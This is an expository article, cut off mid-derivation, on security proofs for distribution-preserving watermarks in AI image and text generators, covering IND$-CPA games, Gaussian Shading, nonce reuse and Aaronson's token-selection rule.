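# Indistinguishability proofs for distribution-preserving AI watermarks: what IND-CPA security certifies and what it leaves open

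## Keyed sampling and the security games behind the proofs

A watermark for AI-generated content is a hidden signal that a provider builds into text, images, audio or video during generation, so that someone with the right key can later recognise the content as machine-made. Providers and platforms want watermarks to trace misinformation, spot coursework written by chatbots, and keep generated text out of the training data for future models. Article 50 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to mark outputs in a machine-readable format. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) discusses this requirement alongside similar rules in China and California.

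Hiding a signal in content normally means changing the content, and providers do not want to make their models' output worse. Since 2023, cryptographers have built watermarks that avoid this problem by replacing the generator's random numbers with numbers the provider computes from a secret key. A proof in the style of encryption theory shows that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked output from ordinary output. This is a strong guarantee about quality, but it does not cover whether the mark survives editing, whether an outsider can fake it, or whether it points to the right provider. Cryptographers define those properties separately.

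### Replacing the dice

A generative model is a randomised sampler, so the same prompt can give different outputs. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) writes a randomised algorithm as A(x; r), where x is the input and r the random coin flips. Together, x and r determine the output. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts by drawing an array of Gaussian random numbers, called the latent, and refines it step by step into a picture.

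*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a watermark as three algorithms. Setup produces a secret key. Wat takes the key and a prompt and returns a response. Detect takes the key and a piece of content and returns true or false. Detect does not take the prompt, which is realistic because a teacher checking a suspicious essay would not have the prompt that produced it.

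Many designs for Wat alter the output distribution. A 2023 text scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues uses a hash function to favour part of the vocabulary at each step, and its detector counts the favoured words. For images, the Tree-Ring scheme adds circular patterns to the frequency spectrum of the latent. *Towards a Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Thietke, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls marks like Tree-Ring distribution-changing and contrasts them with distribution-preserving marks, which leave the probabilities alone and replace only the source of the randomness. A generator whose source of randomness is replaced in this way is a keyed sampler.

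Suppose the model gives probability 0.7 to the next bit being 1. An ordinary sampler draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u is at most 0.7. The keyed sampler computes u from the secret key and applies the same rule. If u looks uniform to everyone without the key, they see a 1 seven times in ten, as before. But the key holder can recompute u and, over a long text, will notice that the 1s go with small values of u and the 0s with large ones. Text written without the key has no such correlation.

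The proof now depends on the sampling values looking uniform. A secret list of truly random values would meet this requirement perfectly, but Christ and colleagues point out that it would work only for a single response no longer than the list. A provider with millions of users needs a short key it can reuse.

### The vocabulary of the proofs

A pseudorandom generator (PRG) is an efficient algorithm that stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. A pseudorandom function (PRF) produces pseudorandom values on demand. Given a key k and a query, it returns what looks like an entry in an enormous table of random numbers. With a PRF called F, a sampler can set the random number for token j of a response to F(k, r, j), where r is a label for the response. Two responses with the same label would share their random numbers, so r has to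 be a nonce, a value used only once with a given key. Rosulek (2021) stresses in the textbook chapter *Security Against Chosen Plaintext Attacks* that a nonce need not be random or secret.

We can make "no efficient test" precise by measuring a distinguisher's advantage. A distinguisher is any program that tries to tell two situations apart. Here it faces either the real system or an ideal one, and it outputs 1 to guess that the system is real. Its advantage is the gap between the probability that it outputs 1 with the real system and the probability that it outputs 1 with the ideal one. Blind guessing has advantage 0 and perfect recognition has advantage 1. The security parameter, λ, sets the length of the key. A scheme is secure if every distinguisher whose running time is polynomial in λ has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as λ grows.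 For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not, since an attacker could repeat the attack a polynomial number of times and add up the gains.

The proofs rely almost entirely on two techniques, reductions and hybrid arguments. A reduction turns any successful attacker on the new scheme into a successful attacker on an older component, such as a PRF, so the scheme is secure if the component is. A hybrid argument connects the real system to the ideal one through a chain of intermediate systems, each differing from the previous one in a single detail. If no efficient program can detect any one of these changes, and the chain is not too long, then no efficient program can tell the real system from the ideal one.

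### Two games

Cryptographers state what encryption should achieve as a game between an attacker and a referee. The standard one is IND-CPA, "indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack":

1. The referee draws a secret key and flips a hidden coin.
2. The attacker submits messages of its choice and receives their encryptions under that key, choosing each new message in the light of earlier answers.
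3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The referee encrypts the first or the second, depending on the coin, and returns the result.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, then guesses the coin.

The scheme is IND-CPA secure if no efficient attacker guesses correctly with probability noticeably above one half. Deterministic encryption is never IND-CPA secure, because the attacker can ask for an encryption of the first message in step 2 and check whether the same ciphertext comes back in step 3. Encryption therefore needs a fresh value each time, for the same reason that a keyed sampler needs a nonce.

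The second game, IND$-CPA (the dollar sign stands for random coin flips), changes step 3. The attacker now submits one message, and the referee returns either its encryption or a string of truly random bits of the same length. The attacker has to say which it received. Security here means that ciphertexts look random even to someone who chose the messages.

Rosulek uses the hybrid method to prove this property for a simple scheme. The scheme encrypts a message m by picking a random λ-bit value r and sending r together with F(k, r) XOR m, where XOR flips the bits of m wherever the other string has a 1. The proof first replaces F with a table of truly random entries. An attacker who noticed the swap would have broken the PRF, which is the reduction. The second step forbids r from repeating. With q ciphertexts, the chance of any repeat is at most about q²/2^(λ+1), by the same arithmetic as the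 birthday paradox, so this change is also hard to detect. Each message is now XORed with a fresh random mask, which makes the result uniformly random. The last step lets r repeat again, which adds the same small term to the bound and leaves ciphertexts that are uniformly random bits. In total, the attacker's advantage is at most the advantage against the PRF plus about q²/2^λ.

IND$-CPA implies IND-CPA, because if encryptions of every message look like noise, encryptions of any two messages look like each other. The converse is false, which matters for watermarks. Adding 64 zeros to the start of every ciphertext in an IND$-CPA scheme, for the recipient to discard, gives a counterexample. (Rosulek sets the two-zero version as an exercise.) The new scheme is still IND-CPA secure because the zeros are there whichever message the referee picked. An attacker on the old scheme could add the zeros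 itself, so an attacker on the new scheme does no better.

When these ciphertexts drive a sampler, their 64 leading zeros leave a pattern in the output. In an image generator where each bit sets the sign of one number in the latent, the first 64 numbers would be negative in every image. Anyone able to roughly recover the latent from an image would see a run of signs that chance produces once in about 18 quintillion images. In the text sampler, if the first 64 bits set the first value of u, that value would be practically zero, and every response would start with a 1 even when the model gave 1 a low probability. The encryption still hides which message it carries, but it doesn't hide the presence of a message, as an unnoticeable mark must. The ciphertexts fail IND$-CPA because an attacker can use the zeros to tell a single ciphertext from random bits with advantage 1 − 2^(−64).

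Watermark papers do not always distinguish carefully between IND-CPA and IND$-CPA. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) defines undetectability as a negligible "IND-CPA" advantage, but the property it needs is IND$-style indistinguishability, meaning that marked output looks like unmarked output.

### Prisoners and nonces

The idea predates generative AI and comes from steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a message. The standard story is from a 1983 paper by Simmons, in which two prisoners, Alice and Bob, plan an escape in letters that the warden reads. In 2002, *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, turned the story into a security game. The warden may sample innocent letters freely and also gets access to a box that either hides messages of the warden's choosing or ignores them and produces ordinary letters. Alice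 and Bob are safe if no efficient warden can tell which kind of box it is. Hopper and colleagues also considered a weaker test, in which the warden tries only to work out which of two messages a letter hides. They rejected it because they held that the essential requirement is that the warden can't detect a message at all.

One of their constructions is recognisably a keyed sampler. Alice encrypts her message with an IND$-CPA scheme. She and Bob share a public function that outputs 0 and 1 equally often. For each bit of the ciphertext, Alice draws snippets of innocent text until the function maps one to that bit. She sends the matching snippets, and Bob applies the function to them to recover the ciphertext, which he then decrypts.

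The proof is a reduction that turns any warden into an attacker on the encryption scheme. The attacker passes the warden's messages to its own referee, runs the rest of Alice's procedure on the string that comes back, and gives the result to the warden. If the string was a ciphertext, the warden sees exactly what Alice would send. If it was random bits, the warden sees ordinary text, because choosing a snippet to match a fair coin leaves the distribution of snippets unchanged. The attacker's advantage therefore equals the warden's. The watermark proofs have the same structure, with a generative model in place of innocent text. Anyone who can detect the watermark can distinguish the ciphertext from random bits by running the generator on it.

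Hopper and colleagues assumed that every snippet contains a minimum amount of unpredictability. Watermarking can't rely on this assumption, because a chatbot user can ask for something with only one possible answer, and the watermark must stay hidden there too. Christ and colleagues could drop the assumption because, while Alice could only draw samples, a language model provider sees the probability of every token and so knows when there is randomness to use.

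Two years later, *Nonce-Based Symmetric Encryption* by Rogaway defined encryption as a deterministic function of key, nonce and message. In earlier definitions, the encryption algorithm itself chose the nonce at random. Rogaway let the attacker choose the nonces as well as the messages, provided that no nonce repeated. Such an attacker is called "nonce-respecting". The motive was practical, since books wrongly described a simple counter as a safe starting value for CBC, a popular encryption mode.

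Rogaway's results also quantify "negligible". For a counter-based scheme built on an idealised cipher with n-bit blocks, the IND$-CPA advantage is at most σ²/2^n, where σ is roughly the number of blocks in the attacker's queries. With 2^40 blocks of 128 bits, about 17 terabytes of data, the bound is 2^(−48), or about one in 280 trillion. Rogaway records an objection to the whole approach, that looking like random bits is beside the point for encryption, but a sampler needs bits that look random. Thietke and colleagues therefore based on Rogaway's definition their proof for Gaussian Shading, an image watermark that uses a cipher to choose the latent.

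### Five properties, and which of them the game covers

Christ and colleagues define *undetectability* through a game in which a distinguisher sends any prompts to two boxes, choosing each prompt after seeing earlier answers. The first box always holds the ordinary model. The second holds either the ordinary model again or the marked one, under a random secret key. The scheme is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher has only a negligible advantage in telling which model the second box holds. This also guarantees quality, because any efficient test on which marked answers scored worse would itself be a distinguisher. The guarantee covers tests on thousands of answers together as well as tests on one. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) concede that a watermark may not strictly need undetectability, since some noticeable changes would do no harm. They argue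 for it because nobody can check quality separately for every use of a model.

*Single-output preservation*, usually called distortion-freeness in the literature, is weaker. It requires only that one output, averaged over random keys, has the original distribution. Several outputs under one key may be strongly correlated. Suppose an image watermark produces only dogs under some keys and only cats under others, with the keys in the right proportions. A single picture would reveal nothing, but ten pictures from the same provider would reveal the pattern. Zhao and colleagues make this point with a model that produces only excellent pictures of dogs. The problem also occurs in a text scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which reuses a stored random seed. Christ and Gunn observe that the first word of every response is then biased the same way. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic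 Automata* lists that scheme as detectable because any mark that distorts is detectable. The conclusion is right, but that reason doesn't apply, because the scheme leaves single responses undistorted. It is detectable because it reuses the seed across responses.

*Soundness* means that content produced without reference to the key almost never triggers the detector. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the Gettysburg Address as an example of a text that should be unmarked with high probability. The probability is over the random choice of key, and the guarantee holds for each fixed text, whatever its style. A sound watermark therefore avoids a bias of style-based detectors, which falsely flag non-native writers of English more often, according to evidence cited by Christ and colleagues.

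*Robustness* means that the detector still finds the mark after a stated kind and amount of change. The definition must limit the changes because an attacker could replace the whole text with unrelated human writing, which a sound detector should not flag. Francati and colleagues therefore define robustness against changes to a given fraction of the symbols. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) lets the attacker query both the marked model and the detector, and requires that any text containing a long enough passage close to a marked response still pass verification. Even without editing, detection needs some randomness in the output. If a prompt has only one possible answer, the marked model must give that answer, so the output cannot carry a mark.

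*Unforgeability* means that nobody without the marking key can make new content that the detector accepts. Soundness does not guarantee this, because it covers only text unrelated to the key, and a forger can collect marked outputs and work from them. If "new" means anything the model did not output word for word, unforgeability contradicts robustness. When someone changes one word of a marked answer to make it defamatory, a robust detector will still attribute it to the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest running two tests on the same mark, a tolerant one for detection and an exact one for assigning blame. The alternative is to forbid only forgeries that differ substantially from everything the model produced.

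The IND$-CPA game, adapted to watermarks, covers undetectability, and with it single-output preservation against any efficient observer. The game has no detector, and its attacker never edits an output or submits a fake one for checking, so the result has no bearing on the other three properties. If Wat ignores its key and runs the ordinary model, and Detect always returns false, the scheme is perfectly undetectable but useless. If Detect always returns true instead, the scheme is just as undetectable and no edit can remove the mark, but it flags all human-written text as watermarked.

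Earlier work also distinguished these properties. Hopper and colleagues used a separate game to define robustness against a warden who tampers with messages, and treated the integrity of hidden messages as a further condition. Rogaway defined authenticity separately from privacy.

### Why every proof begins with "if"

All these theorems prove that the mark is undetectable if the PRF or cipher is secure. Nobody has proved undetectability without such an assumption, and Christ and colleagues show why that would be hard. An observer with unlimited computing time can detect any sound watermark that has a key of bounded length and that its own detector regularly finds.

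The attack tries every possible key. For each one, the attacker runs the detector on outputs from the ordinary model and the suspect one, looking for a key that flags many of the suspect model's outputs and few of the ordinary model's. With the constants in the proof, a 256-bit key and a detector that catches nine in ten marked outputs require roughly 3,200 outputs from each source. A few thousand samples therefore contain enough evidence to detect the mark, but the attacker can't feasibly search 2^256 keys to find it.

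A proposed key is easy to check by running the detector and counting the results. Problems whose solutions are easy to check make up the class NP. If P equalled NP, every such problem would also be easy to solve, so the key could be found quickly and every watermark of this kind would be detectable. An unconditional proof that even one of these watermarks is undetectable would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open question in December 2026. Proving that P differs from NP would not be enough to prove a watermark undetectable, because it would show that some problems are hard in the worst case, while cryptography needs problems that are hard when the key is random.

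The usual minimal assumption of that sort is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. PRFs exist if and only if one-way functions do, and the text watermark of Christ and colleagues needs no stronger assumption. Hopper and colleagues held that secure steganography also exists if and only if one-way functions do. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) dispute one direction of this in *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate*, arguing that provably secure steganography does not necessarily imply one-way functions. The dispute does not affect the key search above, which relies only on the watermark's own detector.

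A working system also has to specify a function and a key length. Gaussian Shading uses ChaCha20, a widely used cipher with a 256-bit key. Thietke and colleagues assume that ChaCha20 is IND$-CPA secure because nobody has published an attack on it that beats generic methods, though they add that no real cipher strictly meets the asymptotic definition. Pseudorandom codes, which add error correction so that the mark can survive some damage, rest instead on the assumption that certain noisy systems of equations are hard to solve. Two watermarks can therefore have the same security theorem even though one relies on a cipher that analysts have attacked for years and the other on a much newer construction.

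## The proof for image generators

Diffusion models suit this kind of proof because, with the usual samplers, the provider draws a random latent once and everything after that is deterministic. *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) replaces that draw with one computed partly from a secret key, and gives a proof that the images look unchanged to anyone without the key. Thietke and colleagues found this proof too narrow because it covers only one image per user, so they wrote a more general one. One step in the new proof is wrong as written, but the conclusion still holds.

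### From identifier to image and back

Stable Diffusion, the image generator in these experiments, builds a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from a latent of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, or 16,384 in all. Gaussian Shading hides a 256-bit user identifier in their signs:

1. The provider gives each user a random 256-bit identifier and makes 64 copies of it, enough to fill all 16,384 positions.
2. ChaCha20 stretches the secret key and a nonce into a keystream of 16,384 bits. The provider XORs the keystream with the copies to get the ciphertext.
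3. Each ciphertext bit sets the sign of one latent value, positive for 1 and negative for 0. The size of the value stays random.
4. The generator refines the latent into an image as usual.
5. To detect the mark, the provider runs the generator approximately backwards from the finished image. This inversion gives an estimate of the latent. The detector reads off the signs, XORs them with the same keystream and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit.

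The copies are there because inversion introduces errors. People share pictures without the prompts that produced them, so Yang and colleagues invert with an empty prompt. Someone may also have compressed or resized the picture before inversion.

The sampler in step 3 computes each latent value as z = Φ⁻¹((u + c)/2), where c is the ciphertext bit, u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the bell curve. The result falls in the lower half of the curve when c = 0 and in the upper half when c = 1. The general version cuts the curve into more slices, so each value carries several bits. Using two bits per value doubled the capacity, but the share of bits read correctly from distorted images fell from 97% to 86%, and the designers settled on one bit.

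A toy version with eight latent values shows the whole cycle. The identifier is the two bits 1 0, copied four times. The keystream is 01110110, the first eight bits of the cipher's test output for an all-zero key and nonce in *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (Nir and Langley, 2018).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied identifier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
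| Keystream | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ciphertext | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random u | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Latent value | 0.67 | 0.13 | −1.28 | 1.64 | 0.47 | 0.99 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Estimate after inversion | 0.52 | −0.08 | −1.10 | 1.71 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.06 | −0.61 |
| Bits read from the signs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After XOR with keystream | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

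In this made-up run, inversion flipped the signs at positions 2 and 7, where the values were close to zero. The odd positions now hold 1, 1, 1, 0 and the even ones 1, 0, 0, 0, so the vote still returns 1 0. If the provider keeps the key and changes the last byte of the nonce to 2, the keystream begins 11000010 and the ciphertext becomes 01101000. It differs from the old ciphertext in four of the eight places, which is the average for two random strings of that length.

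Decrypting an unmarked image in the same way yields bits that behave like coin flips, so about 128 of the 256 will match any given identifier. The detector therefore needs a threshold, which the designers calculate from the binomial distribution. Requiring 167 matches keeps the chance of a false alarm below one in a million for a single identifier. A provider that compares each image with a million users' identifiers needs 184 matches for the same overall rate. The false-alarm rates measured on 50,000 ImageNet photographs were close to those calculated from the binomial distribution.

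### The reduction

Suppose a program D can tell marked images from ordinary ones. It chooses identifiers and prompts, asks for as many images as it likes, and finally outputs 1 for "marked" or 0 for "ordinary". The proof uses D to build a program B that attacks ChaCha20. B plays the IND$-CPA game in the form Rogaway gave it, where the referee answers every request with a ciphertext or every request with random bits, and no nonce repeats. B works as follows:

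1. When D asks for an image with identifier m and some prompt, B makes 64 copies of m and sends them to the referee with an unused nonce.
2. The referee returns a string y of 16,384 bits.
3. B uses y to set the signs of a latent, exactly as the watermark's sampler would, runs the generator on the prompt, and gives D the image.
4. When D stops, B outputs whatever D outputs.

If the referee is sending ciphertexts, D sees exactly what a provider using Gaussian Shading would produce. If it is sending random bits, D sees ordinary images. To check the second claim, write f for the bell curve. Given a positive sign, the sampler's density is 2f(z) above zero and nothing below, and a negative sign gives the mirror image. A fair coin picks each half with probability ½, and ½ · 2f(z) = f(z), so the latent is exactly Gaussian. Therefore

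Pr[B outputs 1 | ciphertexts] = Pr[D outputs 1 | marked images]

Pr[B outputs 1 | random bits] = Pr[D outputs 1 | ordinary images]

Subtracting one line from the other shows that B's advantage against ChaCha20 equals D's advantage against the watermark. B takes only slightly longer to run than D, because its only extra work is generating the images.

The only requirements on the generator are that sampling and image generation are efficient and that neither uses the secret key, so that B can run both itself. The proof does not depend on how the network works or on the quality of its images. It also does not involve inversion, because only the detector uses it.

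### The attacker who always answers "marked"

Thietke and colleagues present the result as a guessing game. After the attacker has seen some marked images, the referee flips a coin and sends one more image, either marked or ordinary, and the attacker has to name which it is. The chance of a correct answer is

½ · Pr[answers "marked" | marked] + ½ · Pr[answers "ordinary" | ordinary].

According to the proof, an attacker shown an ordinary image has no information, so it guesses and is right with probability ½, and on a marked image it does at most negligibly better. Neither claim is true of every attacker. An attacker that always answers "marked" is right on every marked image and wrong on every ordinary one. One that answers "marked" only when the picture is mostly blue might be right on 20% of marked images and 80% of ordinary ones. Security requires only that an attacker's probability of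 answering "marked" differ at most negligibly between the two kinds of image.

The standard form of the proof keeps the two cases together. Let p₁ be the probability that the attacker answers "marked" when the image is marked, and p₀ the probability that it gives the same answer when the image is ordinary. Its chance of being right is

½p₁ + ½(1 − p₀) = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀).

The reduction bounds the difference p₁ − p₀ by the advantage against ChaCha20, whatever the individual values of p₁ and p₀. The attacker therefore wins with probability at most ½ plus half that advantage, which is what Thietke and colleagues wanted to show.

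The original proof by Yang and colleagues bounded the difference, so it is sounder on this point than the later version. They took their definition from Hopper and colleagues' work on steganography. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) describes that work's notion of secrecy as identical to undetectability.

### Quality scores

The reduction also quantifies the quality guarantee that comes with undetectability. Any efficient program that scores images from 0 to 1 can be turned into a distinguisher that outputs 1 with probability equal to the score. Its overall probability of outputting 1 is the average score, so the averages for marked and ordinary images can differ by at most the advantage against ChaCha20. For scores from 0 to 100, the maximum gap is a hundred times larger, which is still far too small to measure.

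The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual measure of image generators, compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. FID has no upper limit, so its average could in principle hide rare extreme values, but watermarking can change the proportion of batches scoring above any chosen threshold by no more than the bound. If human judges could reliably tell watermarked images from unwatermarked ones, a codebreaker could use their judgments to attack ChaCha20, even though the judges are not programs.

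Individual users may still get bad pictures. The theorem implies that they get them about as often as they would without the watermark.

### Counting sign patterns

Yang and colleagues describe Gaussian Shading as leaving the distribution of the latent unchanged. This would be exactly true if the ciphertext were truly random, but ChaCha20 has too few inputs for that. With 2^256 keys and 2^96 nonces, the scheme can produce at most 2^352 different sign patterns for a fixed identifier, out of the 2^16384 that an ordinary latent can have.

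A marked latent always has one of the patterns the watermark can produce, while an ordinary latent has one with probability at most 2^352/2^16384 = 2^(−16032). The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Here it is at least 1 − 2^(−16032). Letting the identifier vary too allows 2^256 possibilities per pattern, which hardly changes the result.

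The gap remains even when inversion makes errors. Suppose an observer recovers the latent from an image with up to 20% of its signs wrong. Each marked pattern then accounts for about 2^11828 possible readings, and all the marked patterns together account for at most 2^12180, a fraction 2^(−4204) of the total. An exhaustive search through keys and nonces could therefore identify a single image as marked almost without error, whereas the general attack on sound watermarks needed thousands of outputs.

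The distributions barely overlap, and they look alike only to observers who cannot carry out that search. To preserve the distribution exactly, a provider would have to store 2,048 bytes of truly random key for each picture.

### When a nonce repeats

Yang and colleagues' definition compares one marked image with one ordinary image. That is enough for single-output preservation, but a service that makes many images needs a stronger definition. They also left open how often the provider should change the key or nonce, which determines whether the watermark is undetectable.

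If the provider fixes both, a user's identifier encrypts to the same ciphertext every time, and all 16,384 signs are the same in every latent that user receives. Thietke and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this in their game. The attacker asks for a marked image, then submits the same identifier and nonce for the challenge, inverts both images and compares the signs. If they match, the challenge image carries the mark. The attacker doesn't need the provider's model, since another diffusion model can do the inversion.

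The match doesn't have to be perfect. Two unrelated latents agree in about 8,192 signs, with a standard deviation of 64. If inversion got only 80% of the signs right, with independent errors in the two images, the latents recovered from two marked images would still agree in about 11,100 signs, more than forty standard deviations above chance.

Giving users different identifiers does not help if they share the key and nonce. Nir and Langley warn that repeating a nonce reveals the XOR of the two messages, because the keystream cancels out. In Gaussian Shading each message is a block repeated 64 times, so the XOR of two messages is also a block repeated 64 times. In the toy example, a second user with the identifier 1 1 gets the ciphertext 10001001. XORing this with the first user's 11011100 gives 01010101, a repeating pattern that is visible without the key.

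Reusing the nonce also affects the pictures, which Thietke and colleagues measured with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They computed FID five times on 1,000 images generated from the captions of COCO, a photograph collection. To measure variety, they generated 100 images from each of ten prompts and compared them in pairs with LPIPS, a metric that is higher when two pictures look more different.

| Configuration | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (higher is more varied) |
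|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 66.75 | 0.630 |
| Same key, new nonce for each image | 66.65 | 0.627 |
| Same key, same nonce | 68.97 | 0.547 |

With fresh nonces, the FID changed by 0.10, well within the spread of about 0.7 between repetitions. With a reused nonce, it rose by 2.2, and images made from the same prompt had similar layouts. A third measure, the CLIP score, stayed at 0.331 throughout. It measures how well each image fits its caption, whereas the effects of reusing a nonce appear mainly when several images are compared.

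In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) independently found the same problem when they used Gaussian Shading with a fixed key as a baseline for their own watermark. FID rose from 76.4 to 77.9 on COCO captions and from 63.5 to 69.9 on prompts written for Stable Diffusion. LPIPS fell from 0.757 to 0.650. They also trained a small neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images, and it perfectly identified marked images it had not seen.

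The original paper reported an FID of 25.20 with the watermark and 25.23 without. Gunn and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the published code, which draws a new key for every image. Both results are correct but describe different systems. Only the version with new keys has the claimed quality, and the paper did not state that providers had to deploy that version.

FID does not always detect a repeated nonce. *Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several members of the original team, reports an FID of 25.15 for Gaussian Shading with a fixed key and 25.23 for unmarked images, a difference that is not statistically significant. But when the researchers drew 80,000 latents with the key and message fixed and ran five standard tests for a Gaussian distribution, Gaussian Shading failed all five. An unchanged FID is therefore weak evidence that a watermark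 preserves the distribution.

### The cost of fresh nonces

Thietke and colleagues recommend keeping one fixed key and using a new nonce for every image. Their proof covers this arrangement for any number of images. Drawing a new key each time, as the published code does, is equally secure but takes more storage, because a key is 32 bytes and a nonce is 12.

Detection is difficult because the provider does not know which nonce belongs to a submitted picture. In ordinary encryption the sender attaches the nonce to the message, but a watermark's nonce would have to be stored in the latent and survive inversion. If the provider writes the 96 bits into the latent once, a single misread bit produces a completely different keystream. Even if inversion got 99% of signs right, it would recover all 96 bits only 38% of the time. If the provider writes the bits many times without encryption, anyone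 can detect the repetition, and the signs no longer look random.

The provider therefore has to try every nonce it has ever used. Thietke and colleagues criticize the scheme for both its storage and its running time, but the running time is the more serious problem. The nonces for a billion images take up only 12 gigabytes, and a provider could avoid storing them by using a counter, which Nir and Langley accept as a source of nonces, and remembering only the latest value. It would still have to try every nonce, and each one requires 2,048 bytes of keystream, so checking one image against a billion nonces means generating about 2 terabytes.

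Every extra comparison also adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the provider has recorded which user each nonce belongs to, and so makes one comparison per nonce. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at one in a million across a billion nonces, it must require 191 matching bits out of 256, instead of the 167 needed for a single comparison. Gaussian Shading can meet the stricter threshold on clean images, where it reads almost every bit correctly, but that threshold tolerates less damage to the image.

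Choosing nonces at random carries a small risk of repetition. DragonFly BSD's *ChaCha20 and XChaCha20* documentation sets a limit of 13 billion messages per key for random 96-bit nonces, which keeps the chance of any repeat to about one in a billion. A draft from the Internet Research Task Force extends the nonce to 192 bits, so random nonces practically never repeat. A provider that uses a counter instead avoids repeats as long as it never resets the counter or shares the key.

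### Gaussian Shading++

*Gaussian Shading++* avoids the search by hiding the equivalent of a nonce in the image. It splits the latent into halves of 8,192 values. One half carries a random seed, encoded with a pseudorandom code so that it looks random and can survive some errors. The other half carries 32 copies of the 256-bit identifier, encrypted with a keystream computed from a hash of the seed and a fixed secret key. The detector inverts the image, decodes the seed, recomputes the keystream and reads the identifier. The provider needs to store only its fixed keys, however many images it makes. The PRC image watermark of Gunn and colleagues also avoids the search, by taking the signs of the whole latent from a pseudorandom code.

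The drawback is that the seed is a single point of failure. If the decoder gets the seed wrong, it also gets the keystream wrong and cannot read the identifier, no matter how well the identifier's own half has survived.

In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues prove IND$-CPA security with a hybrid argument in three steps:

1. They replace the hash of the seed and secret key with a random value. This step treats the hash function as a random oracle, meaning a public table of random entries that anyone can look up one at a time. An attacker who doesn't know a k-bit secret key hits the right entry with probability at most 2^(−k) per attempt.
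2. They replace the encoded seed with random bits. An attacker who noticed would have broken the pseudorandom code.
3. They replace the keystream with random bits. An attacker who noticed would have broken the generator that produced it.

After the last step, the identifier is XORed with true randomness, so both halves of the latent have uniformly random signs. The reduction from images to ciphertexts then applies as before.

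The paper's definition of the game oddly requires the attacker's final message to differ from the messages it submitted earlier. This would exclude the ordinary case of one user asking for two pictures, since both carry the same identifier. Even an encryption scheme that always turned the same message into the same ciphertext could pass under this rule. But the proof never uses the restriction, so it also covers repeated identifiers.

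The length of the seed is a more practical problem. In the theorem, the seed grows with the security parameter, which makes repeats negligibly rare. The experiments used 32-bit seeds, which allow only about 4.3 billion values. By the birthday bound, an attacker who collects roughly 77,000 images from one account has an even chance of having two with the same seed. Their identifier halves would then have the same signs in all 8,192 positions, apart from inversion errors. Finding the pair takes about 3 billion comparisons, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. An attacker could therefore detect the tested system's watermark at a scale that a commercial service would soon reach. A 128-bit seed would stop this attack, but the code would have to recover four times as many bits from the same 8,192 values.

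A second version of the scheme lets anyone check for the mark. The provider publishes the keys for the pseudorandom code and the keystream, and keeps only a signing key secret. Yang and colleagues accept that this version is not undetectable, because anyone can use the public detector to distinguish marked images from ordinary ones.

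## The proofs for text generators

A diffusion model draws its random latent once, at the start. A language model makes a random choice for every token, and each choice changes the probabilities for the next. Getting the probabilities right for a single token is easy, but it is harder to give every token of every response fresh pseudorandom numbers that the detector can later recompute from the text alone.

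### Aaronson's rule

Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), described a watermark he had designed at OpenAI while on leave from his work on quantum computing. For each possible next token i, a PRF turns the secret key, the few preceding tokens and i itself into a number u_i between 0 and 1. If the model rates several tokens equally likely, the sampler picks the one with the largest number. The lecture skipped the general case, which *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* gives in an equivalent form. The sampler picks the token with the largest value of

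u_i^(1/p_i),

where p_i is the model's probability for token i. Suppose the text so far is "The weather was" and the model allows three continuations:

| Next word | Probability p | Number u | u^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| wet | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| cold | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.44 |

The sampler writes "wet". "Cold" had the largest u, but the exponent handicaps unlikely words, and 0.85 to the fifth power is only 0.44.

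The handicap is exactly the right size. Assume that the u_i are independent and uniform, and call u_i^(1/p_i) the token's bid. A bid is below t when u_i is below t^(p_i), which happens with probability t^(p_i), so the bid has density p_i · t^(p_i − 1). Token i wins with a bid of t if all the other bids are below t. That has probability t raised to the sum of the other tokens' probabilities, or t^(1 − p_i). Multiplying the two gives

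p_i · t^(p_i − 1) · t^(1 − p_i) = p_i.

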